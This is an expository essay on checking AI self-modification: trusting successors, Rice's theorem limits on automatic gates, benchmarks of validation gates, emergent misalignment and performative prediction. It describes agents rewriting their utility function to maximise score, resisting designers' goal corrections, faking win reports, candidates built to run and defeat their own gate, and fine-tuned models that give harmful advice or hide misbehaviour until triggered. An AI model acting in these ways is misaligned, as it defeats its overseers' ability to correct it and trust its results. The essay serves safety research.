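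Self-modification can cause both kinds of impairment. A candidate that discards failure reports will become confident in its rules whether or not they work. A candidate that trims its log to save memory may lose the record that a certain repair once broke the shared library, and become more likely to try it again.

In a reply to critics, van Fraassen (1995) wrote that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period of dysfunction when he would hear the sirens. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not act on the beliefs he expected to have then, and he did not adopt those beliefs in advance. A system that foresees an impaired successor has an easier remedy, since it can reject the candidate.

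More often the incumbent is unsure whether the successor is impaired. In the earlier example, the new rule had a 70 per cent chance of being good and the better test was right 90 per cent of the time. A sound successor would be about 95 per cent confident in the rule after a pass, while an impaired one would be just as confident after any result. If the chance of impairment is 10 per cent, an incumbent that learns of this confidence should put the probability that the rule is good at about 92 per cent. If the chance of impairment is 50 per cent, it should put that probability at about 80 per cent. The successor's confidence is still evidence, but the incumbent has to discount it by an amount that depends on the chance of impairment, and it cannot rely on the successor to estimate that chance.

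### Why free evidence helps, and when it does not

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024) notes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and that Janina Hosiasson had published a forerunner in 1931.

The proof compares choosing one act in advance with choosing after seeing the evidence. Let *e*_k be the possible results and *U*(*a* | *e*_k) the expected utility of act *a* given result *e*_k. Then

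max_a Σ_k P(*e*_k) *U*(*a* | *e*_k) ≤ Σ_k P(*e*_k) max_a *U*(*a* | *e*_k)

On the left, the agent must use the same act for every result, while on the right it can choose the best act for each result and may still choose the same one every time. The evidence therefore cannot lower expected utility, and expected utility rises if some possible result would make the agent prefer a different act.

The right-hand side assumes that whoever acts after seeing *e*_k will choose the act that is best by the present agent's probabilities, updated on *e*_k. That assumption fails if the agent changes its updating rule in the meantime. Suppose the test in the earlier example is now free, while a good rule still saves 2 days and a bad one still loses 5:

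| Who decides | When it adopts the rule | Expected value in days |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, without the test | Never | 0 |
| Incumbent, after the test | After a pass | 1.11 |
| Successor that ignores failures | After any result | −0.1 |
| Successor that reads results backwards | After a failure | −1.21 |

The evidence is free and equally accurate in the last three rows, but it leads to a loss in two of them. So the incumbent cannot value a change to its updating rule as it would value new evidence, because the rule determines how the system interprets evidence, and changing it affects the interpretation of everything the system learns afterwards.

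The inequality also implies that an ideal Bayesian agent would never expect to gain by changing only its updating rule. By its own probabilities, no other rule can use the same evidence better than choosing the best act for each result. It could still gain from a successor that collected more evidence, remembered more or worked faster. Real agents fall short of the ideal and may gain a great deal from a better rule. To learn this, an incumbent has to compare how well decisions made under each rule turned out, because applying its faulty rule more carefully would not reveal it.

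Demski and colleagues prove a version of this result for agents that choose by expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour directly. The theorem requires very little trust in the later version, which has nothing left to decide.

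Trust matters more when an agent makes each choice separately. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses one of two buttons, forgets doing so and then presses again. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5 and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks the other press has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, red is the better choice, so it may get $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to press green.

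They prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself, even though it does not know what it will do later, if traps of this kind are ruled out and each self-modification is limited to a single response. They consider one of their other assumptions too strong, namely that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They also expect limits on trust to remain in more realistic theorems, because an agent cannot have seen all the consequences of a permanent change to itself at any finite time.

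### Whose goals judge the change

A successor may reason well and still have different goals from the system that created it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that at each step chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. Its example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By submitting a certain command instead of a move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum score of 1 in every situation.

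Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it now expects 0.6 points per step, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so its total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 points per step under the original function. Its total would then be 1 under the original function and 10 under the new one.

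| Type of agent | How it evaluates the change | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the future utility function | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By the present function, as if its behaviour would stay the same | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By the present function, allowing for its changed behaviour | 6 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to it and may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement, so an agent that breaks ties at random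 is also safe.

For the coding agent, the risk might be that its aim changes from "users' programs work" to "the tests pass". The successor would do very well by its new aim. A gate that scored each candidate by the candidate's own aim would behave like the hedonistic agent, so the gate has to use the incumbent's aim.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified original goal. If it is supposed to learn its goal from people, it may modify itself to stop learning, because further learning could change its current goal. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected reward in the short run. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the board program so that it reports wins that never happened. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but a real system is unsure of this.

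### When to defer

An incumbent can trust a candidate successor on some matters without trusting it on all of them. On matters of fact, it can treat the candidate's probabilities like a weather forecaster's and check them against a record. Suppose the candidate was 95 per cent sure that each of 40 rules would turn out well, and 30 did. If it is then 95 per cent sure of another rule of the same kind, the incumbent should be about 75 per cent sure, unless it has other evidence. Somebody other than the candidate has to record the outcomes, because a candidate that discards its failures will appear well calibrated.

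The incumbent should also keep any evidence that the successor will not have. If the incumbent has a record that a repair once broke the shared library, and the successor's log will omit it, the successor's higher confidence in the repair gives the incumbent no reason to raise its own. If the successor offers a proof, the incumbent can verify it with a fixed proof checker and does not need to trust the successor.

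A successor's good forecasting record is no reason to defer to it about goals. It could predict breakages more accurately and give less weight to preventing them. But a current system that refuses every change of goal also preserves its designers' mistakes. Corrigibility includes not interfering when people try to modify or shut down a system, and Demski and colleagues describe it as a case of the system trusting people. Under this approach, the coding agent would reject a new goal that its successor preferred, but would let the people responsible for it correct the goal, even if its current utility function counted the correction as a loss.

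## Can an automatic check accept every good change and no bad one?

An ideal automatic check would accept every new program that is better than the current one and reject all others, so nobody would have to trust the new program's own reasoning. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check can do this for unrestricted programs, however much computing power it has. Their proof builds on older results about how much one program can determine about another.

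### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show that. But a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No checker that always finishes can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

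Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever deletes customers' data. They could take any program *M* and write a new program that first runs *M* in isolation and then deletes the data. The new program deletes the data if and only if *M* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily tell whether a program contains an instruction to delete data. A gate that rejected every program with such an instruction would keep the data safe, but it would also reject programs in which the instruction never runs.

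*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that nobody can currently certify as safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is that no such number exists. Certifying the program as safe would therefore prove the conjecture. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so the program will pass any test that anyone is likely to run.

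### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser and colleagues use a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent *p* outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0. Now take any gate *V* that always reaches a decision, and let the candidate *q* be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on itself, computing *V*(*p*, *q*).
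2. If the gate accepts *q*, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, it outputs 1.

| Gate's decision | Output of *q* | True score of *q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as the incumbent | False adoption |
| Reject | 1 | 1, better than the incumbent | Missed improvement |

Suppose a proposed new program, *q*, runs the check on its own code, then produces a bad output if the check accepts it and a good output if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way. *q* needs access to its own code to do this, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that such a program exists. The argument assumes that the check always reaches a decision, because otherwise *q* might wait forever and never output anything.

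A version of the coding agent that contained a copy of the gate could run the gate on its own code before each repair, and repair the bug properly only if the gate rejected that code.

The proof also works for more realistic scores, such as the share of users' bugs that an agent repairs. It requires only that the score depend on what a program does and that at least two programs get different scores. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit method for constructing a candidate that defeats a given gate, much as a system might learn to exploit its evaluator. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

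### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues show that no gate can reliably find even one improvement in a list of candidates, although this doesn't require judging every candidate correctly. The result holds even if the gate can read the code of the program that writes the list. Suppose the list contains one unusual candidate, followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The unusual candidate runs the gate and outputs 0 if the gate would choose it, and 1 otherwise. If the gate chooses it, the choice is not an improvement. If the gate chooses anything else or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

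Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and decides correctly at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Because it always stops, only finitely many sequences of coin flips can affect its decision. An ordinary program could run the gate on all of them and choose the more likely decision, which would always be correct. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist.

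The statistical gates described earlier are consistent with this result because they limit only the probability of wrongly adopting a change, and they may almost always reject a change that is only slightly better.

Hiding the gate can prevent a proposer from deliberately building the candidate that the gate misjudges. That candidate still exists, so the gate is not right about every candidate. Secrecy also weakens with use, because the proposer learns something about how the gate works from each acceptance or rejection. A gate that changes with experience still misjudges some candidate in each state it can reach, though the candidate differs from state to state.

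### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues show that a perfect search is possible if the system limits how long it runs each program and how many candidates it considers. Let *J*_T be a score that counts only what a program does within *T* steps. The system runs its current program for up to *T* steps, does the same for each candidate in turn, and returns the first one with a higher score. It must also limit the time it spends generating each candidate. The search then always ends, returns only candidates that improve *J*_T, and finds an improvement if there is one among the candidates.

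For example, testing the coding agent and 100 candidates on one bug, with a limit of 10 minutes each, would take at most about 17 hours. But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. A version that needs 11 minutes to produce a perfect repair scores 0. Over a series of updates, the time-limited score can rise at every step while the true score falls.

The self-referring candidate fails under these rules because it runs out of time. Suppose it finished in *h* steps, with *h* no greater than *T*. To score it, the gate would have to simulate all *h* steps, which would take at least *h* steps. But the candidate has to run the gate and then produce its output, so it would take more than *h* steps. This is a contradiction, so the candidate cannot finish within *T* steps. It scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

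A gate that ran candidates for fewer than *T* steps to save time would be vulnerable again. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must take roughly as long as that limit on some programs. If it were faster, a program would have time to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Pérez-Acle built such a program against each of eight checkers, at eight limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole limit was always right, and one that ran it for half the limit was always wrong about the program built to defeat it.

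Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But this can take far too long. A program with only 100 bits of memory can have about 10^30 states, and going through them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle shows that in the worst case an always-correct checker cannot do much better than this.

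### What a proof gate misses

A proof gate accepts a candidate only if it comes with a valid proof that *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). Checking a finished proof always ends, and the gate is sound if its axioms prove only true statements about programs. A Gödel machine uses a proof gate.

Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A computer could work through all possible proofs and list every pair of programs that the gate would accept, but no computer could list every improvement. Suppose a program *q* outputs 1 on input 0, so that it is an improvement on *p* exactly when *p* does not output 1 on that input. A complete list of improvements would eventually identify every program that does not output 1 on input 0, and running the programs would identify every one that does. Together these would decide, for every program, whether it outputs 1 on input 0, which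 Rice's theorem rules out. The gate cannot miss only finitely many improvements, because adding those to its list would complete it.

Pérez-Acle describes a safe program that a sound safety gate cannot accept. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gate would accept, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound gate can never accept such a certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the gate's code. Someone could add it to the gate's approved list, but the enlarged gate would fail to accept another safe program of the same kind.

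Whether evidence can settle a requirement also depends on how people phrase it. Pérez-Acle asks which requirements a gate could confirm for every program, if every verdict needs evidence that a computer can check in finite time:

| Requirement | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
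| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Make an entry in the audit log on a given input | No | Yes |

A record of the required log entry permanently proves that the program complied, but good behaviour so far cannot prove that a program will never perform a forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends basing requirements, where possible, on something a program visibly does. Such requirements are easier to certify, but a log entry is only useful if it is connected to the harm people want to prevent.

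An incomplete gate can still accept every change its users need. Suppose they need the coding agent to be able to reorder its tests without dropping any. A simple program can compare the old and new lists of tests and approve every such edit. Linux uses a sound but incomplete gate for programs that extend its kernel, the core of the operating system. The gate admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

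A simple check may reject many good programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a certain type with three to five internal states. A check that rejected any machine containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. A more detailed check could accept more safe machines, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

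### Gates that consult a person

The theorems of Moser and colleagues apply to gates that are programs and always reach a decision, but not to gates that consult a human reviewer, because a candidate cannot run the reviewer as part of its own code. The reviewer can also ask for new evidence, change the test or decline to decide.

This does not show that a person would make fewer mistakes. If a reviewer only follows a fixed written procedure, a computer could follow it too, so the theorems apply to it. A candidate may also be able to predict a reviewer's decision from earlier ones. Moser and colleagues treat human oversight as a way to base decisions on something outside the automatic loop, but their theorems do not establish how well it works.

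### Worst cases and ordinary programs

These theorems show that every automatic gate fails on some candidate, but not how often such candidates will come up. Scrivens's limit assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap on whatever the gate measures, whereas the theorems based on Rice's result apply even to a gate that can read all of a candidate's code.

Pérez-Acle measured how often simple tests give the wrong result on 2.2 million randomly generated programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the longest unsafe programs, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But when Pérez-Acle tested whether programs revealed a secret, up to 0.37 per cent of the harmless ones failed at every limit from 64 steps upwards. These programs published the same endless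 sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that a fast method can solve the halting problem for almost all programs in one common model of a computer, whose tape ends on one side. As programs get longer, the share that run off the end of the tape before repeating any internal state approaches 100 per cent. Such a program never reaches its instruction to halt, and a short simulation is enough to detect this. The proof does not work if the tape is endless in both directions. For that model, they offer a simple check that identifies programs with no instruction to halt, but it settles only about 13.5 per cent of cases.

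Both results show that a check can succeed in most cases even when no check can succeed in every case. But they are weak evidence about self-modifying agents, because useful candidates are not random programs. A check that almost never fails on random programs may fail often on candidates selected for high scores, which can include cheats like the Darwin Gödel Machine's false fix.

The theorems also do not show that a particular change is unpredictable. If the coding agent's only change is to raise its time limit from 10 minutes to 12, an engineer may be able to work out all the effects. The agent's new testing rule is hard to judge for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing how often an edit to one file breaks another. Even a perfect automatic check for programs could not determine that from the agent's code alone.

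### Claims that nobody can certify a general system

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) draws a much stronger conclusion from these limits. It argues that it is impossible in principle to guarantee that a superintelligent system will not harm people. Its argument uses a program that runs another, arbitrary program and then performs a harmful action. The combined program does harm exactly when the arbitrary program stops, and no checker can determine whether every program stops, so no checker can correctly identify every harmful program.

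They apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language includes an operation that harms people. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by restricting the system, because solving problems such as epidemics and climate change requires a fully general programming language and information about the whole world.

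The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, and that they choose which ones to build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A system could also be very capable without running arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that complex programs may be hard to predict in practice.

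CSER's reply refutes the impossibility claim. A program that prints one line and stops is easy to verify, even if it is written in a language that can express any computation. The reply does not settle the harder question for engineers, which is whether anyone can build a highly capable system whose important properties people can prove.

Another claim is that nobody can certify a general system as persistently safe while it remains free to rewrite itself, so only narrow systems, or systems that have stopped changing, can be certified in this way. The argument applies Rice's theorem to the change. It assumes that a fixed rule turns each version into its successor, and that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Whether the two versions are both safe or both unsafe, rather than one of each, is then a property of the current version's behaviour. If some versions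 have this property and others lack it, no program can determine for every version whether it has the property.

This theorem does not support the whole conclusion. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers every request, and the rule of change removes its answers to all requests but one. Then no successor is safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the change will make it unsafe. No program can decide for every version whether the change will turn it from safe to unsafe, but only because no program can always tell whether the current version is safe.

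Under other rules, such as one that installs whatever program the current version has written, the effect of a change is undecidable even if the current version is known to be safe. But a particular series of changes may still be easy to certify. For example, an agent that only updates the version number in its greeting each day will never start deleting files, even though it keeps changing forever.

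The conclusion therefore depends on requiring one certifier to work for every program when any change is allowed. It also depends on defining a "general" system as one that makes unrestricted changes to itself, which excludes an agent that adopts only changes it can prove safe, however many kinds of work it can do.

Supporters of the claim also argue that a supervisor cannot solve the problem, because it would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would therefore need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument assumes that the supervisor has to work out the system's behaviour by itself. If the system must supply a proof with each change, a short, fixed program can check the proof, even if finding it took a far more capable system.

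Another part of the argument assumes that the verifier checks only the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A system could then behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. But a verifier that analyses the code can sometimes rule out bad behaviour on every input, for example by showing that a program has no way to delete data.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from the same kind of limit. It accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, but doubts that any general procedure could certify that a system is aligned (pursues the right goals) wherever people might use it. The theorems support this conclusion if the procedure has to be right about every system, but they don't rule out a proof that one particular agent cannot edit its own gate.

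## Do tests before adoption predict behaviour afterwards?

Most gates in use run a candidate on a few tasks and adopt it if it does well. A version's score is known to be a weak guide to the quality of its descendants. It may also be a weak guide to the version's own performance in later work. In 2026, several research groups checked this by retesting changes on tasks that had not been used to decide whether to adopt them.

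### Checking the gate against unseen tasks

EvoPathBench, a trading benchmark by Lin and colleagues, contains 1,800 streams of tasks. In each stream, an agent trades through five episodes and may rewrite its stored rules after each one. The score is the return after trading costs, minus penalties for breaking risk limits. Before the first episode and after every chance to update, the experimenters test a frozen copy of the stored rules on episodes from which the agent never receives feedback.

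A third of the streams repeat one market pattern, such as a steady trend, in all five episodes. Another third have two episodes of one pattern and then three of unrelated patterns, to test whether later learning damages what the agent learned first. In the remaining third, the pattern reverses after the third episode.

In a separate experiment on the gate, the agent proposed several new versions of its rules at each update, and the gate accepted one or none after a validation test. The experimenters then ran every candidate, including the rejected ones, on unseen episodes. They compared an open gate with a stricter one that required an improvement and set a limit on losses in individual cases.

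| Result | Open gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improved unseen results | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates that the gate selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Share of the possible gain that the gate captured | 69.0% | 47.2% |
| Harmful adoptions | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |

Validation was only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting whether a candidate would help. The stricter gate used the same weak test as the open one and only required more evidence from it.

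The stricter gate still raised the agent's score on unseen episodes, by 0.37 points in familiar conditions and 1.42 points in changed ones. When most proposals are useless or harmful, a gate can help just by rejecting most of them.

With four candidates per update instead of one, the best candidate was 0.50 points better, but the gap between it and the one the gate chose also grew. The agent's score rose by 0.19 points in familiar conditions and fell by 1.46 in changed ones. This is consistent with the gate picking candidates that happened to suit its validation episodes.

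### Gains that reverse when conditions change

The benchmark uses two kinds of unseen episode to test how well learning carries over. Near episodes have new prices and settings but otherwise resemble the ones the agent learned from. Transfer episodes also change how the agent sees the market or which opponents it trades against. SkillOpt, a method that makes small edits to a rule document and keeps those that raise a validation score, gained 0.76 points on near episodes and lost 0.27 on transfer episodes. Another method, SkillGrad, gained 0.56 and lost 0.38. The best method, SkillBoost, gained 1.60 points on near episodes but only 0.54 on transfer episodes.

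Lin and colleagues tested one frozen set of rules written by SkillBoost 50 times on one near episode and 50 times on one transfer episode. On the near episode, an agent with the rules beat the agent without stored rules in 43 runs, by an average of 0.82 points over all 50. On the transfer episode, it did worse in 48 runs, by an average of 1.86 points. Repeating only the near episode would have given a gate more and more evidence for rules that failed on the transfer episode. A statistical certificate likewise covers only the kind of task that the gate sampled.

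Averages can also hide occasional large losses. After learning unrelated patterns, the SkillOpt agent got worse at its original task in 20.8 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the agent that stored nothing (23.6 per cent). But when it got worse, it lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the other agent. A gate that tested a handful of old tasks could easily miss the few bad cases.

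Scores on old tasks can also mislead when the world has changed. In one stream where the pattern had reversed, one SkillBoost candidate gained 12.1 points on the newest task but lost 2.9 on average on earlier ones. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks and lost 8.9 on the new one. The second had the higher overall average, although the first suited the current market better. SkillBoost rejected both because it limits how many cases a candidate may make worse. The gate's scores could not show whether a loss on an old task meant that the agent had forgotten something useful or dropped a rule that no longer applied.

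These results all come from trading, with five updates per stream and two underlying language models. Trading results are noisy, and a good decision can lose money. Software tests that clearly pass or fail may agree with later results more than 56 per cent of the time. The benchmark shows that a plausible validation test can be nearly uninformative, but it doesn't provide a figure for the coding agent.

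### Fixing one failure and causing another

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a more specific kind of damage in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their agents carried out long tasks in software applications, worked at a command line and handled customer-service conversations. After a failure, an agent could write itself a new rule, which was kept only if it passed a gate that the agent could not edit.

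This gate replays stored sessions with the new rule in force where possible. It uses up to three sessions that contained the same kind of failure and up to two protected sessions, in which at least one measure had been good. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion, coherence and correct use of tools. The rule passes if its target measure rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

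Over 16 runs, the gate rejected 383 rules on replay and passed about 420. Of the rejected rules, 211 had improved on the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. The other 172 had not improved on the failure. So one in three of the roughly 630 rules that helped with their own failure did detectable damage elsewhere. A gate that retested only the original failure would have accepted those damaging rules too.

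The true proportion could be lower, because some of the damage may have been chance. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons, and the gate rejects a rule if even one score drops by 0.05. If each score had a 3 per cent chance of dropping that far by luck, the gate would reject a harmless rule 46 per cent of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same result.

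It could also be higher, because the gate detects only damage that affects its stored sessions. If a rule harms one in ten of the things the agent used to do well, replaying two protected sessions chosen at random will reveal the harm only 19 per cent of the time. The coding agent's rule of testing only the edited file would pass this replay if both sessions came from small programs whose files do not depend on one another.

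Some sessions cannot be replayed. Repeating a command-line task, for example, would mean rebuilding the environment the agent worked in. The gate then uses a weaker test, in which the rule stays in force for the next three sessions. The gate keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. This test has no protected sessions, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere. It also compares different tasks before and after the change.

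Three sessions are very little evidence even about the original failure. When the gate has no history for a failure, it treats the failure as having happened in every session before the new rule. Suppose the failure happens in half of all sessions and the new rule does nothing. The rule still has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing, because it is rejected only if the failure occurs in all three sessions. In the four runs on command-line tasks, where the gate had to rely on this test, it rejected no rules.

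Rules that pass separately may also do harm together. In one run on the application tasks, the agent with self-written rules at first scored 0.017 higher than an otherwise identical agent without them. By the last quarter of the run it scored 0.016 lower, and its active rules had increased from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The system also retests its whole set of rules on stored failures, but this check detects only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could miss a small decline spread over many tasks.

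The agents with rules had higher average task scores than those without in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. The experiment shows that self-written rules often cause damage. It does not show how much the gate improved the final results, because it had no comparison group of agents that accepted every rule they wrote.

### When a narrow change to the weights spreads

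Changing a model's weights can affect more of its behaviour than adding a rule, because the same weights produce everything the model does. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, recommendations of violence as a way to make quick cash and arguments for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

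Suppose the coding agent retrains its model on its own past repairs, and some of those repairs contain security holes. When the gate tests the new model on 10,000 bugs, the new model repairs more of them than the old one did. That result would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the model answers a customer who asks for medical advice. If 5 per cent of the model's answers to general questions had become harmful, asking 59 such questions would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. But whoever designs the test would have to think of including questions unrelated to bugs.

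Later experiments have found the effect in other models and with other training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

Training data can cause misalignment without looking dangerous. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports a misalignment rate of 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning on a set of aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after fine-tuning on crude humour about bodily functions. Another group had found a rate of about 4 per cent after training on misaligned code. A reviewer who found nothing malicious in the training examples could therefore still approve a harmful change.

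These rates are hard to interpret. Most studies ask a small number of open questions and use a language model to judge the answers. According to Domingues and colleagues, the result can change considerably with the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some answers may also look misaligned only because the model has become less capable.

The EMERGE benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on insecure code will obviously write more of it. For nearly every harmful training set, it also has a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the content of the training answers, not from retraining itself. Across eight models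 and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A test before adoption that checked only an overall safety score could therefore miss a large change in a particular behaviour.

The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good training examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. The experimenters later traced most of this to a difference in answer length. When they equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Domingues and colleagues also describe remedies that hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

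Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found early signs that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds up, a gate could use that activity before fine-tuning to pick out the questions most likely to get misaligned answers afterwards.

### When adopting a version changes the work

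All of these tests treat later tasks as outside the system's influence, but a deployed system often affects the tasks it will meet. In one of EvoPathBench's two kinds of market, for instance, the agent's own trades move later prices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. It gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

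They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that arise when version θ is in use, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss of version θ on case *z*. A gate that uses recent records to test a candidate θ′ against the incumbent θ estimates

E[ℓ(*z*; θ′)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

After adoption, what matters is

E[ℓ(*z*; θ′)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ′)

The second quantity is called the performative risk. The two quantities can differ no matter how many records the gate has, because all the records were collected while the incumbent was in use.

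Suppose the coding agent also forecasts what share of its repairs will break another file. Its colleagues take extra care when the forecast is high. With no forecast, 20 per cent of repairs break something, and every point in the forecast lowers the real share by half a point. The agent fits its first forecast to the old records and then refits it to new records after each adoption:

| Version | Forecast, fitted to the latest records | Share of breakages after adoption |
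|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 13.75% |

Each version matches the records available before its adoption and is wrong afterwards. The errors shrink as the forecast approaches 13⅓ per cent, where it equals the real share. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point. A version at this point has the lowest possible loss on the cases that arise while it is in use, so retraining on those cases would produce the same version.

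They prove that retraining converges on a single stable point under two conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and the distribution must not be too sensitive to changes in the model. In the example, the limit is a one-point change in breakages for each one-point change in the forecast. The real sensitivity is half that, so each round halves the distance to the stable point. If colleagues reacted more strongly, the corrections could get larger with each round.

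In some cases, no stable point exists. Suppose colleagues run the full test suite whenever the forecast is at least 50 per cent, and otherwise run no tests. Suppose also that the suite prevents every breakage, and that without it every repair breaks something. If the agent forecasts 100 per cent, nothing breaks, so it next forecasts 0. Every repair then breaks something, so it returns to 100 per cent. It alternates between the two forever, and each forecast fits the latest records perfectly but is completely wrong once it is in use.

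A stable version need not be the best one. One measure of the agent's accuracy is the average squared error of its forecasts, counting each breakage as 1 and each sound repair as 0. At the stable forecast of 13⅓ per cent, the error is about 0.116. If the agent forecast 22.5 per cent instead, only 8.75 per cent of repairs would break anything. That forecast would be much too high, but the error would fall to about 0.099, because rarer breakages make outcomes easier to predict. A gate that tests forecasts on records from the stable version would always reject this one, because its error on those records is larger.

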